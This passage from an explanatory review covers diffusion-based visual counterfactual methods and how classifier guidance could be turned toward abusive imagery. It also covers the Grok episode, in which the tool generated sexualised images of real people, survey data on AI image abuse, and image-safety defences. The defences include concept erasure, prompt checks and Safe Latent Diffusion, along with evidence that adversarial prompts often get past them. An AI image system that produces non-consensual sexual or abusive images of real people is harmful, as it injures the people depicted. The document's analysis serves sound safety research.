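DVCE had the best FID and the most meaningful changes, but people judged only 34.7 per cent of its pictures realistic. Blended Diffusion did better on realism partly because it sometimes failed to make the requested change. In one case it was supposed to turn a siamang, a black-furred gibbon, into a gorilla but left the photograph almost unchanged. 80 per cent of participants called the result realistic, while only 20 per cent saw meaningful features of a gorilla. Even so, DVCE's realism score is low for a method meant to produce realistic pictures, and its good FID does not reflect this.

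SVCE changed the photographs least, measured by the sum of absolute pixel differences. DVCE changed them about 2.5 times as much as SVCE, and Blended Diffusion changed them nearly three times as much as DVCE. DVCE was also slow, taking about three minutes for six pictures on a 2017 data-centre graphics card, or five minutes with cone projection.

### Replacing the robust classifier

Farid and colleagues used the generator to filter the classifier's gradient. In classifier-free guidance, the difference between the generator's two predictions gives the direction it associates with a label. The program divides the picture into patches and discards the classifier's gradient in any patch where it points too far from this direction.

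On ImageNet, this filter made the pictures more realistic, improving FID from 21.7 to 14.0, but reduced the share that received the new label from 98 to 83 per cent. DVCE changed the label about as often, at 84 per cent, but had a worse FID of 23.9. The filter also avoided the need for a robust classifier trained on similar data, which may not exist for a specialised subject.

Farid and colleagues also checked one of their explanations against real photographs. The counterfactuals suggested that a classifier failed to recognise young bald eagles because they lack the adult's white head. The researchers found 50 photographs of young bald eagles online, and the classifier misclassified 88 per cent of them.

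DiG-IN (2023) adjusts the starting noise and the numerical form of the text input. Stable Diffusion can run without adding fresh noise during generation, so these two inputs completely determine the finished picture. DiG-IN generates a picture, measures the classifier's score and the distance from the photograph, then traces the gradient back through the entire generation to adjust both inputs. It repeats this until the picture is good enough. The classifier therefore never has to score a noisy picture.

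Two features help DiG-IN stay close to the photograph. It starts from noise and text that reproduce the photograph, then swaps the old label in the text for the new one. It also locates the main object and penalises changes only outside it, so the object can change shape and colour while the background stays the same.

In a user study, people judged 76.0 per cent of DiG-IN's pictures realistic, against 40.4 per cent of DVCE's. They preferred DiG-IN's picture in 59.5 per cent of comparisons and DVCE's in 18.1 per cent, and rated the two equal in the rest. A robust classifier is therefore not necessary for convincing counterfactuals. However, DiG-IN's generator was trained on a much wider range of pictures and was also given text naming the wanted object, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the optimisation.

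### Newer methods

The classifier and the generator can push the picture in conflicting directions. *CLEAR* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in a flow model, which computes the direction to move the picture at each step. The two conflict when the classifier's gradient points partly against that direction. Conflicts were frequent in all five tasks and became more common towards the end of generation, although by then they were usually weak.

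CLEAR splits the gradient into a part that opposes the generator and a part at right angles to it, then weakens only the opposing part, more so when the conflict is stronger. In a test that added or removed smiles in portraits, this gave an FID of 2.18 and changed the label in 99.6 per cent of cases. Leaving the gradient intact worsened FID to 4.47. Removing the opposing part completely gave an FID of 3.66 and changed the label in 95.6 per cent of cases. Moderate conflict with the generator seems to be useful, presumably because the generator would otherwise restore the original expression.

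CLEAR also replaces the distance penalty with a stricter constraint. It estimates which region matters to the classifier, allows guidance only there, and copies every pixel outside the final region from the original photograph. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that an identical background does not prove that the region is the right one or that its edges blend in well.

They also compared CLEAR with DVCE on photographs of cougars and cheetahs, using a version of FID that does not reward a method for leaving its originals unchanged. CLEAR scored 35.5 and DVCE 54.1, where lower is better. A 2025 method that also confines changes to a region scored 26.6. On horses and zebras, CLEAR changed the label in 99.9 per cent of cases and DVCE in 57.8 per cent.

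Sevellec and colleagues moved most of the work into training. Their method, CounterFlow, learns a direct path from pictures of one label to pictures of another, without passing through noise. During training, the program takes a small batch of pictures with each label, say frogs and ships, and pairs every frog with the ship whose learned features are most similar. The network learns to move along the straight line between them. A second training goal penalises the network if the classifier doesn't recognise the result as a ship, and the weight of this penalty increases towards the end of the path.

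To make a counterfactual, the user supplies only the photograph and the new label. The network moves the picture along the learned path without a classifier gradient or distance penalty. The result stays close to the original because of how pictures were paired in training. When Sevellec and colleagues paired pictures at random instead, results on CIFAR-10 moved further from the original label's photographs, with FID rising from 117 to 125, but the classifier still accepted 99.9 per cent of them. Even without good pairs, the results seem to stay fairly close to the originals.

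With the proper pairing, CounterFlow produced the new label in every case on CIFAR-10. FastDiME, a faster version of an earlier diffusion method, did so in 16 per cent of cases and needed about 900 times as much computation per picture. In most of the paths that Sevellec and colleagues illustrate, the label changes early, and the remaining steps make the change more plausible.

The tests covered only handwritten digits and 32-by-32-pixel photographs, so the results were far too low in quality to be mistaken for real photographs. CounterFlow can also change an image only from one label it trained on to another. Its training uses the classifier's predictions, so explaining a different classifier would probably require retraining the network.

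Other recent methods also change where the classifier is used. *FiRe* (2026) replaces guidance along the denoising path with fixed-noise refinement, and gives the classifier directly predicted clean images. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) gives the generator built-in concepts that people can understand, so that a user can switch one on or off. This method needs no separate classifier for noisy images, but it seems less suited to explaining a classifier that someone else has already trained.

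### Counterfactuals and ordinary image editing

Commercial editors now offer much of what these methods aim for. OpenAI advertises that Images 2.6 keeps characters and products consistent over several rounds of editing, and Ideogram says its edits leave the rest of the picture untouched. These are the companies' own claims, but researchers have also started using such editors to make counterfactual pictures.

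*Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) used the Chinese model Qwen-Image-3.0 to change one object or attribute in each photograph so that the correct answer to a question about the photograph changed. Editing succeeded for 4,396 of 5,079 photographs (86.6 per cent) and cost about 643 yuan in total, or roughly 0.15 yuan per successful edit. Editors were much less capable in 2023, when Farid and colleagues found that InstructPix2Pix, an early model that follows written instructions, often could not carry them out.

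Image editors still sometimes make unrequested changes. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) used FLUX.2 and Gemini Image for edits such as replacing seagulls with pigeons, then checked each result automatically. The check outlines the target object and requires enough change inside the outline and very little outside it. Closeness to a reference image is the same requirement, but it steers the edit instead of being checked afterward.

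The methods differ most in what defines success. When an image editor turns a lynx into a cheetah, the result depends on what the editor learned about cheetahs in its own training. A visual counterfactual has to be labelled a cheetah by a particular classifier, so it can reflect any mistaken associations that classifier has learned. Counterfactuals can therefore show a developer that the classifier has confused bees with flowers, which an editor's images can't do, though they may be more attractive.

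Someone who can describe the picture they want will probably find it easier to type an instruction, and will likely get a better result. The evidence is indirect, because Zeng and colleagues' comparison includes no commercial editor. A classifier or another scoring model has a clearer advantage when the goal is hard to put into words. DiG-IN, for example, examined a single unit that influenced a classifier's "fiddler crab" label. Raising the unit's activity in a photograph of a crab made the background sandier, and lowering it removed the sand. Nobody could have typed the right instruction without already knowing that the unit responded to sand.

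## How could this be used for abuse, and has it been?

The calculation that turns a lynx into a cheetah works for any label a classifier can score, including "violent" or "hateful", and for any photograph, including one of a real person. Researchers have warned about this kind of misuse since at least 2022, but the research literature appears to contain no documented case of it. The best-documented recent abuse came from a far simpler tool, an editing feature on a social network.

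### What an abuser would need

Misusing the method requires a generator's weights, a classifier for the unwanted category, a reference image, some programming skill and a suitable graphics card. The weights and the reference image are easy to get, because several companies publish the weights of capable generators and many people have photographs of themselves online.

A suitable classifier is harder to find. Some of the safety classifiers that platforms and researchers use to filter images are public, but a classifier that filters well may still steer image generation badly. Augustin and colleagues note that their method needs both a diffusion model and a robust classifier for the relevant kind of picture. Most published robust classifiers recognise the categories in general collections such as ImageNet, mainly animals and objects. An abuser might therefore have to train one on a large collection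 of labelled offensive pictures. For child sexual abuse material, possessing that collection would itself be a serious crime in most countries.

The method also takes some skill. Oueslati and colleagues say that counterfactual methods that depend on an external classifier are fragile and hard to deploy. Published research code somewhat reduces the skill needed.

Steering needs more memory than ordinary generation. *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Na, Kang and colleagues, 2025) reports that making four pictures at once with an older version of Stable Diffusion took 8.2 gigabytes without steering. Steering away from unsafe content raised that to 45.4 gigabytes, or 22.8 at lower numerical precision. Carvajal Reyes, Fontbona and Tobar (2025) ran similar experiments on a single high-end gaming card in *Towards SFW sampling for diffusion models via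 external conditioning*. Both teams were trying to prevent unsafe pictures, but steering toward them needs about the same computing resources. The hardware requirements would probably deter casual users more than determined ones.

### What the reference image adds

A generator guided only by a label produces an arbitrary picture of the labelled category, which may disturb viewers but usually targets no one. When the reference image is a photograph of a real person, that person becomes the victim. In their review of AI-generated pornography, Döring and Le (2026) similarly distinguish between purely synthetic images that resemble no real person and deepfakes, which can show anyone.

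The distance term in the combined objective does not measure whether people will recognise someone. If a program redraws a photograph of a tabby cat with a torn ear as an oil painting, nearly every pixel changes, but the owner still recognises the cat. If the program only repairs the ear, very few pixels change, but the picture could now show any tabby. Methods that keep most of a photograph intact will often keep a person recognisable, but only as a side effect. They may also keep the background, which could make a fabricated picture more believable to people who know the place.

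The reference image can also be a picture that many people already know. Hateful memes often alter a familiar drawing or photograph to attack a person or group. In 2023, Qu and colleagues tested whether Stable Diffusion could produce new variants of known hateful memes, aimed at a chosen target. With one of their methods, 24 per cent of the pictures combined features of the original meme with features of the target. They used fine-tuning and editing methods, so the study shows that the generator could make such variants without a classifier's gradient.

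*On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2023) describes a different danger, in which an attacker tampers with a generator's training pictures. Users who enter certain harmless prompts may then receive pictures resembling particular hateful memes. The researchers point out that such a picture can seem innocent until the viewer recognises the meme's hidden meaning. They chose their test prompts with some care and did not, for instance, use a request for a photograph of a kippah, the Jewish skullcap, to trigger an antisemitic meme.

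Hidden meanings make hateful pictures hard to filter, but they also limit classifier guidance, because a classifier can only steer towards a meaning that its training covered. A reference image avoids this limit because the person who chooses it supplies the meaning. The meaning may also be spread across several images. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) studies hateful intent in picture stories that a user builds over several requests, where each panel can look harmless by itself.

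### A safety score also gives a direction

An app for people who are afraid of snakes could use a classifier to estimate the probability that each picture shows a snake, and blur every picture above a certain threshold. The app needs only that probability, but anyone who has the classifier's weights can also compute its gradient, which shows how to change a picture of a garden hose to lower or raise the probability.

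With only two labels, "snake" and "no snake", these two directions are exact opposites. Write z for the logarithm of the odds of "snake". Then

∇ log p = (1 − p) · ∇z

∇ log (1 − p) = −p · ∇z

The gradients towards and away from "snake" are both multiples of ∇z, so a classifier that can steer pictures away from snakes can also steer them towards snakes. When p is 0.9, the push away is nine times as strong as the push towards, but this difference gives no real protection because the user chooses the guidance scale.

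Safety researchers already use guidance to steer image generators away from harmful content. Carvajal Reyes and colleagues used CLIP to score each running estimate of the finished picture by its similarity to phrases describing unwanted content. Whenever the score passed a threshold, the program moved the estimate down the score's gradient to reduce that similarity. They tested this on prompts that tend to produce violence, harassment or sexual content. A separate detector found nudity in 15.9 per cent of Stable Diffusion's pictures without the correction and in 5.3 per cent with the best version of it. The researchers note that the method accepts any outside signal with a computable gradient.

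*ASCG* (Kil, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses a classifier that scores half-finished pictures directly. If the classifier detects signs of nudity at any step, the program finds the region responsible and uses the classifier to guide changes mainly there. The method was tested on three sets of prompts designed to draw nudity out of Stable Diffusion, and a vision-language model, which can describe and judge pictures, sorted the results. The share of pictures that were still relevant to the prompt and showed no full nudity rose from 56, 22 and 23 per cent to 89, 84 and 59 per cent. Steering the whole picture at every step raised it less, to 87, 65 and 53 per cent.

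Reference images can also be used defensively. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) describes earlier methods that push each new picture away from a collection of unsafe reference pictures.

Several of these researchers recognised that their safeguards could be used to produce or find harmful content. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2022) steers Stable Diffusion away from inappropriate content using what the generator itself has learned about such content, with no separate classifier. The paper acknowledges that reversing the guidance could produce a model that makes mainly inappropriate pictures. Kil and colleagues likewise warn that someone could use their localisation technique to amplify harmful content. *LlavaGuard* (2024), which presents an openly available safety classifier, notes that people could use it to collect unsafe pictures instead of removing them. Sorting an existing collection this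 way would require only the classifier's scores, not its gradients.

### How good the direction is

Like other classifiers, a safety classifier can rank pictures correctly and still have a misleading gradient. Na and colleagues show this with an example in which each "picture" is a point on a plane. Two scoring functions rank every point in the same order, but one falls off more sharply with distance from the safest point. The program produced the right distribution of points when it followed the correctly shaped function, but strayed noticeably from that distribution when it followed the other.

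Something similar seems to happen with real pictures. When Na and colleagues applied a safety score's gradient directly to the picture as it was being generated, FID on harmless captions worsened from 23.2 to 26.9. Their method instead uses the gradient to adjust the numerical form of the prompt, and scored 22.0. A safety classifier can therefore guide generation rather poorly even when its gradient points in broadly the right direction.

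One version of Carvajal Reyes and colleagues' method, based on a list of sexual concepts, reduced nudity detections to 6.6 per cent. But a broader classifier, which also covers content such as violence, flagged 35.9 per cent of the pictures, up from 30.8 per cent without steering. The researchers suggest that the list covered only sexual content and that lower picture quality may have made some results more disturbing.

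The success of these defences doesn't prove that steering towards harm would work equally well. A generator can avoid snakes by producing almost anything else, such as a hose, a rope or an empty lawn. The gradient has to carry much more information to guide it to a convincing snake, with scales, a head and a plausible pose.

*Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) compares several classifiers as guides for the method of Augustin and colleagues, using ordinary subjects. After each edit, a separate classifier checked whether the picture showed the new subject. Pictures made with the only robust classifier in the comparison passed this check about 70 per cent of the time. Edits guided by the others tended to change the guiding classifier's output without really changing what the picture showed. The robust classifier's pictures also differed more from their originals, with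 a perceptual distance of 0.38 against 0.29 to 0.32 for the rest. A single robust classifier is weak evidence, but the result fits the earlier findings on robust gradients. A robust classifier would give an abuser a more convincing change but less resemblance to the original picture.

Adversarial training protects a safety filter against manipulated pictures, but it would probably also make the filter better at guiding an image generator towards the content it is meant to block. This makes it harder for developers to decide whether to release the filter.

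### Easier ways to make the same pictures

The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried this. A finished picture doesn't normally show which method steered it, and a person working on their own computer leaves no record with a company. An investigator who found such a picture might record it only as AI-generated. A better reason to think abusers rarely use this method is that easier ones work.

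A text prompt alone is often enough to produce offensive images. *Safe Latent Diffusion* collected 4,703 prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion, choosing ones likely to give inappropriate results. An automatic tool rated only 1.5 per cent of the prompts as toxic, but without safety measures Stable Diffusion produced pictures that classifiers flagged as inappropriate 39 per cent of the time. The classifiers were overcautious, with a false positive rate of about 9 per cent, so the true figure is probably lower. *UnsafeBench* (2024) cites a study in which text-to-image models produced unsafe pictures 16 to 51 per cent of the time when users deliberately misled them.

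Generators released later were no more resistant when they ran without safeguards. Na and colleagues gave four of them, all with open weights, prompts designed to produce violent pictures. Another AI model classified between 88 and 98 per cent of the results as offensive or distressing. The prompts came from a hostile test set, so these rates reflect deliberate abuse better than ordinary use, in which such pictures would be far less common.

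A classifier adds little when the generator can already draw the subject, because a text prompt is usually enough. If the generator has learned very little about the subject, perhaps because its developer removed such pictures from the training data, guiding it with a classifier is much harder, since the generator keeps moving the image back towards what it has learned to draw.

Fine-tuning is a more direct way to fill gaps in what the generator can depict, because it trains the generator on the missing subject. In *Generative AI fuels alarming surge in intimate image abuse* (Skeadas, 2026), the head of red teaming at Humane Intelligence, an organisation that tests AI systems, singles out open models as a particular concern because people can fine-tune them specifically for intimate image abuse. The article gives no figures for how often this happens. Fine-tuning also helps abusers because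 one skilled person can share the finished model with many people who lack the skill to make one.

Steering with a classifier and a reference image therefore seems to add little to what an abuser can already do. The most likely exception is a category that someone can recognise from examples but can't describe. Even then, fine-tuning a generator on those examples would probably be easier than training a robust classifier on them. This judgement is based on how the methods work and how easy the alternatives are, because there seem to be no experiments comparing them for harmful content. It also wouldn't hold for every future tool, since a programmer could put classifier guidance behind a simple interface.

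Hosted editors are the easiest route when their safeguards fail, because the user needs no weights, classifier or programming skill.

### The Grok episode

In late December 2025, the social network X introduced a feature that let users edit any image posted there with one click, using Grok, an AI chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. According to Privacy International's May 2026 analysis, *Collateral Damage*, users turned ordinary photographs posted online into sexualised images of real people, including celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors, and regulators in Europe and elsewhere opened investigations.

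The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026) estimates the scale of this abuse. The centre, a campaign group, found that Grok's image feature had produced 4.6 million images on X in the 11 days from 29 December to 8 January. It used an AI tool to find photorealistic, sexualised images of people in a random sample of 20,000. The tool's F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of relevant images it finds, was 95 per cent.

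The tool classed 12,995 of the sampled images, or 65 per cent, as sexualised. Applying that share to the full total gives about 3 million images, or 190 a minute. An AI-assisted search of the sample also found 101 sexualised images of people who appeared to be children, and researchers then checked the apparent ages by hand. The estimate for the whole period is about 23,000 such images.

Sampling error hardly affects the larger estimate. With 20,000 random images, the margin of error is about 0.7 percentage points, or roughly 30,000 images in the total. The estimate for children is based on far fewer images, so sampling error alone could plausibly put it between about 19,000 and 28,000. Mistakes by the AI tool would add to this uncertainty.

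The definition of "sexualised" makes a much bigger difference. It includes any photorealistic person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or in a sexual position or situation. A picture of an invented adult in a swimsuit would count, though it might harm nobody. The researchers also had neither the prompts nor the original photographs, so they couldn't tell which images were edits of a real photograph, whether the person shown had consented, or whether the original was already sexualised.

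For these reasons, 3 million is not an estimate of the number of abusive images or victims. It also excludes drawings and other images that don't look like photographs, and images that people made with Grok but never posted to X. Some of the images clearly showed identifiable people, including a serving deputy prime minister. The study is good evidence that a hosted tool produced sexualised images on a very large scale, but weaker evidence of how many were intimate image abuse.

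X restricted the feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical limits on edits that undress people on 14 January. The sample ends before both changes, so it can't show how well they worked.

Delaney (2026), in *Countless strangers wanted Caitlin dead for doing a 'good deed'*, interviewed Caitlin Roper, an Australian activist whose organisation had campaigned against games with sexual violence. Roper said that people angry about the campaign took her picture from the internet and made sexual deepfakes and images of her being tortured and murdered. She said they also used Grok to digitally undress her and sent her death threats. Her case combines intimate image abuse with gore, and the harm depends on the pictures showing her rather than an invented woman.

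A more serious allegation comes from a survivor of child sexual abuse, who claims that Grok used photographs of her to generate new illegal images (Robins-Early, 2026, *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*). Musk denied being aware of Grok ever producing "any naked underage images".

### How many people experience this abuse

Surveys can reach victims whose images never appear in a public sample. Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (November 2026) summarised a large survey led by RMIT University in Melbourne and published in the *International Journal of Human-Computer Interaction*. *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024), by Umbach, Henry and colleagues, presented an earlier survey covering ten countries. Kate Chaney's *AI now used in one in four cases* (2026), on the website of an Australian member of parliament,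 relays the findings of a third survey, about young people.

| Source of the figures | People surveyed | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Umbach and colleagues | People in ten countries | 2.2% had been victims and 1.8% had been perpetrators |
| RMIT survey, reported by Xinhua | More than 7,200 adults in Australia, Britain and the United States | 7% had been victims since turning 18 |
| Australian Cybercrime Observatory, relayed by Kate Chaney | 1,894 Australians aged 16 to 18 | At least 1 in 25 had been victims before turning 18, or had a close friend who had |

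The first two surveys covered different countries and may have asked different questions, so the threefold difference between their results doesn't show that abuse tripled. Abuse may well have increased, since the tools became better and easier to use. The RMIT survey counted people who had received threats to release AI-generated intimate images of them, as well as people whose images someone had made or shared.

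These figures also depend on what people know and are willing to report. Some victims never find out that an image exists, which would make the true rate higher. Others may mistake an image made with ordinary editing software for an AI-generated one. The figures also don't separate images by the method used to make them, so they could include a few unnoticed cases of classifier guidance.

In the RMIT survey, men unexpectedly reported the abuse more than twice as often as women, at 10.2 against 3.8 per cent. Blackmailers who threaten to release intimate images, a crime known as sextortion, often target young men. This might explain part of the difference, but it is a guess. Women reported worse effects, including fear for their safety and harm to their mental and physical health. Almost 87 per cent of all victims reported at least one effect on their health, relationships, work or finances.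 Nicola Henry, who led the study, said the findings showed that the abuse reaches well beyond celebrities and public figures.

RMIT University's project page, *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse*, lists Google's Trust & Safety Research team among the project's partners. Google makes image generators, but nothing suggests that the partnership influenced the results. In a related paper, *‘It’s still abuse’*, Henry, Beard and Given (2026) gave 7,231 people in the same three countries short invented scenarios to explore how people's judgements vary with who the target is, how the target and the creator know each other, and what the creator does with the image.

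PsyPost's *Perpetrators of AI sexual abuse often view their actions as a joke* summarises a study of people in three regions who make or view such images. Women were much more likely than men to feel empathy for the person shown and disgust towards the creator. The researchers concluded that preventing people from making the images is not enough, because viewing them seems to have become normal for some. People may be reluctant to admit to abuse, so the survey could understate how common it is. Someone who sees the images as a joke seems unlikely to spend days training a robust classifier, especially when an app can make them in seconds.

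### Abuse of children

The Australian figure of 1 in 25 includes people whose close friend was a victim. Several respondents could know the same victim, so the share of young people who were victims themselves is probably well below 4 per cent. The Observatory's report says the figure amounts to at least one affected student, or friend of one, in every final-year classroom in the country.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that searches for child sexual abuse material online and works to have it removed, found more AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in the first six months of 2026 than in all of 2025. Some showed children under two. Part of the increase could come from more or better searching, but that seems unlikely to explain all of it, given how much more capable and accessible image generators became over the same period.

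The IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* describes hundreds of under-18s in Britain who reported nude or sexual images of themselves and said the images had been faked or manipulated. The charity calls these images suspected AI imagery because the children cannot always know whether someone used AI or an older editing program. The distinction may matter very little to the child in the picture, since classmates can recognise them either way.

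## Which safeguards prevent such images from being made?

A developer can intervene when choosing the training pictures, after training, when a request arrives, during the denoising steps, and when deciding whether to publish the weights. Most published tests use Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose developers did not exclude training pictures marked as potentially inappropriate. Many tests measure success with NudeNet, a program that detects exposed body parts, so the evidence is much better for nudity than for gore or hateful imagery. The rates of unsafe images reported in different studies are not comparable, because each study used its own prompts and thresholds.

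### Filtering the training data

Developers filter training data by running a classifier over the pictures and dropping the ones it flags. Stability AI removed sexual pictures this way before training version 2 of Stable Diffusion, though the text encoder had already been trained on unfiltered data.

In *SafeCFG*, Pan, Zha and colleagues (2024) gave versions 1.4 and 2.1 the same prompts. The share of pictures with detected nudity fell from 61 per cent with version 1.4 to 36 per cent with version 2.1, while the share flagged as violent fell only from 46 to 43 per cent. This pattern fits a filter aimed at sexual content, but the two versions also have different text encoders, which may explain part of the difference.

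Filtering removes pictures from the training data, but a generator can still combine what it learned from the rest. For example, a generator that has never seen a cat wearing a crown can draw one if it has seen cats and crowns. Filtering also cannot remove a person who appears only in the user's reference image.

*Safe Latent Diffusion* argues against removing all inappropriate pictures from the training data, because a generator that was not trained on a subject cannot recognise and avoid it. In one test with short, neutral prompts naming 50 countries, Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced nudity 35 per cent of the time on average, and about 9 per cent with safety guidance. Version 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, produced more nudity than version 1.4 with guidance, but filtering and guidance together worked better than either alone.

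Filtering the training data probably hinders steering by classifiers and reference images more than any other change to the generator, because it is hard to steer a generator towards a subject it has barely learned. No experiment seems to have measured how large this effect is.

### Removing a concept from a trained model

Retraining a large generator is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove a concept from a finished one. To remove "snake", for example, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD) fine-tunes the generator until its prediction for that word matches what the original would predict when steered away from snakes. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) and a later method, RECE, instead calculate new values for the weights that connect words to pictures. Selective Amnesia makes the generator forget a chosen concept by adapting techniques from continual learning, the study of how a network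 can learn new things without losing old ones.

Pan and colleagues compared these methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They measured nudity in images generated from prompts likely to produce it, and image quality in those generated from harmless captions.

| Version | Pictures with detected nudity | FID on harmless captions (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 61% | 14.2 |
| UCE | 20% | 16.6 |
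| ESD, weakest setting | 16% | 14.7 |
| RECE | 9% | 18.5 |
| ESD, strongest setting | 8% | 23.7 |
| Selective Amnesia | 8% | 28.1 |

Thorough removal damaged harmless pictures. Removal also carried over poorly to other kinds of content. The weakest version of ESD, trained to remove nudity, reduced the share of violent pictures only from 46 to 37 per cent. Na and colleagues found a similar gap with DUO, which fine-tunes a generator on pairs of unsafe and safe pictures. Of the existing methods they tested, DUO worked best against nudity but was less effective against violence, probably because violence takes so many forms.

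These methods do much worse against someone who is trying to defeat them. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Denoisers for Safe Use of Diffusion Models*, tested them with three sets of prompts other researchers had written for this purpose. The original generator produced nudity for 80 to 96 per cent of the prompts, depending on the set. ESD reduced this to between 42 and 63 per cent, and RECE to between 18 and 65 per cent. The concept therefore often seems to remain in the weights, even though ordinary prompts no longer produce it.

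Cutting the connection between the word "snake" and pictures of snakes might hardly affect classifier guidance, because the classifier's gradient acts on the picture without passing through the prompt. Some versions of ESD change other layers as well, which could hinder guidance more. Nobody seems to have tested either possibility.

### Checking prompts and uploaded pictures

A list of forbidden words misses many prompts that lead to inappropriate pictures, and it can block harmless ones. For example, a list that included "nude" would block a prompt from a collection of harmless examples that describes bridesmaid dresses in "nude tones".

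*SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) checks prompts using the image generator's own text encoder. The encoder adds a marker to the end of every prompt, and the numbers it computes for this marker summarise the whole text. Qi and colleagues collected these summaries for 19,860 prompts, a little under half of them harmless, and used about 80 per cent of them to train a small network to tell safe prompts from unsafe ones. Instead of refusing a prompt that fails the check, the program searches for words to delete until the summary looks safe but still resembles the original, then gives the user a harmless picture.

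At most 5.48 per cent of the hostile prompts got past this check, even when they were of types absent from its training. For commercial text filters, the figure ranged from about 2 to 99 per cent, depending on the filter and the type of prompt. The rewriting step was less reliable. On unfamiliar types of prompt, it removed sexual content in 82 to 89 per cent of cases and other harmful themes in 93 to 95 per cent. A provider more concerned about preventing abuse than about inconveniencing customers could refuse flagged prompts instead of rewriting them.

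*PromptGuard* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds the same learned safety text to every prompt instead of running a separate check. This text consists of numbers in the encoder's internal format, not readable words. To train it, Yuan and colleagues paired unsafe pictures with edited versions in which only the unsafe parts had changed. They then adjusted the text to move the generator's predictions towards the edited picture and away from the original. They trained separate texts for sexual, violent, political and disturbing content and joined them. On average, one safety classifier still flagged 5.84 per cent of the resulting pictures and another flagged 6.18 per cent. The method was 3.8 times as fast as earlier moderation methods because it runs no extra model.

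Neither method checks uploaded pictures. An image editor has to consider the instruction and the picture together, because "Remove the jacket" is an ordinary request for a photograph of a book but may not be for a photograph of a person. A text check could be useless for classifier-and-reference steering, since a label and a photograph can guide the generator without a prompt.

Besides checking uploaded pictures, OpenAI has usage policies, revised in October 2025, that ban non-consensual intimate content and using someone's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI also bans non-consensual intimate imagery.

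Rules against editing pictures of people without their consent are hard to enforce, because a photograph doesn't show whether the person in it agreed to the edit. A provider could refuse to edit any picture of a person, but that would also stop people from fixing the lighting in their own portraits. Most published tests concern text, so it is hard to judge how often checks on uploaded images miss abuse.

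### The mathematics of safety guidance

Safety guidance uses the same rule as classifier guidance, with "safe" in place of "cheetah". Write c for the prompt and x_t for the noisy picture. Then, as Na and colleagues derive,

∇ log p(x_t given c and safe) = ∇ log p(x_t given c) + ∇ log p(safe given x_t and c)

A safety classifier supplies the last term.

Another approach penalises the unsafe label instead of rewarding the safe one. *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models* (2026) does this with general-purpose models that need no further training. Its target can be written as

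p_safe(x) ∝ p(x given c) / p(unsafe given x)^λ

where λ sets the strength. Suppose "unsafe" means "contains a snake" and λ is 1. A picture with a 90 per cent probability of showing a snake then becomes 90 times less likely relative to one with a probability of 1 per cent, which is the intended effect. But a picture with a probability of 0.01 per cent also gains a factor of 100 over the one at 1 per cent, although neither is likely to show a snake. Rewarding the safe label would treat those two almost equally, with weights of 0.9999 and 0.99.

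A penalty on the unsafe label can therefore keep altering pictures that are already safe. This is a good reason to apply it only when a classifier detects unsafe content, as Kil and colleagues do.

### Safe Latent Diffusion and its successors

Safe Latent Diffusion, an early method, adapts classifier-free guidance. At each step, the generator makes three noise predictions, one with a blank prompt, one with the user's prompt and one with a written description of inappropriate content. The program combines them as

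ε = ε_blank + s · [(ε_prompt − ε_blank) − μ · (ε_unsafe − ε_blank)]

Here s is the usual guidance scale, and μ is a grid of weights that the program sets to zero wherever the prompt isn't moving the image towards the unsafe description. At most settings, the correction starts only after several steps, once the layout has formed. The correction also grows wherever its direction stays the same from step to step.

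The researchers made ten pictures for each prompt in their collection at four strengths, and measured FID on ordinary captions.

| Strength | Pictures flagged as inappropriate | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| No safety guidance | 39% | 14.4 |
| Weak | 29% | 15.8 |
| Medium | 19% | 16.9 |
| Strong | 13% | 18.3 |
| Maximum | 9% | 18.8 |

The figure for the maximum setting is close to the classifiers' false alarm rate, so this setting may have removed nearly everything it was supposed to. In a user study, people judged pictures made at this setting at least as good as the originals about 64 per cent of the time, which suggests that FID exaggerates the loss of quality. But in tests by Kim and colleagues, between 48 and 88 per cent of hostile prompts produced nudity despite this guidance.

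*Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that the problem is describing unsafe content too broadly. A single direction that has to cover many kinds of harm is imprecise, so weak guidance misses the unsafe part of an image and strong guidance damages harmless parts.

The SFW ("safe for work") sampler of Carvajal Reyes and colleagues uses CLIP to correct a picture whenever its unsafe score passes a threshold. It calculates the gradient with respect to the estimate of the finished picture, so it does not have to trace the calculation back through the generator, which saves memory. Its best version left nudity detections at 5.3 per cent, slightly above ESD's 4.0 per cent. On prompts tagged as sexual, the sampler reduced detections from 24.7 to 10.3 per cent.

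The sampler did little damage to harmless pictures. A model that predicts how attractive people find a picture gave an average score of 5.08 without the correction and 5.00 with it. On prompts that tend to produce unsafe pictures, the score fell further, from 5.09 to 4.69. The threshold probably explains much of the difference, because it keeps the program from altering most harmless pictures. The researchers suspect that the scoring model favours explicit pictures, so removing them may account for part of the larger fall.

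### SafeCFG

Pan and colleagues moved the safety decision into the blank prompt that classifier-free guidance relies on. SafeCFG passes the user's prompt through a small network, f, and uses the result in place of the blank:

ε = ε(c) + η · [ε(c) − ε(f(c))]

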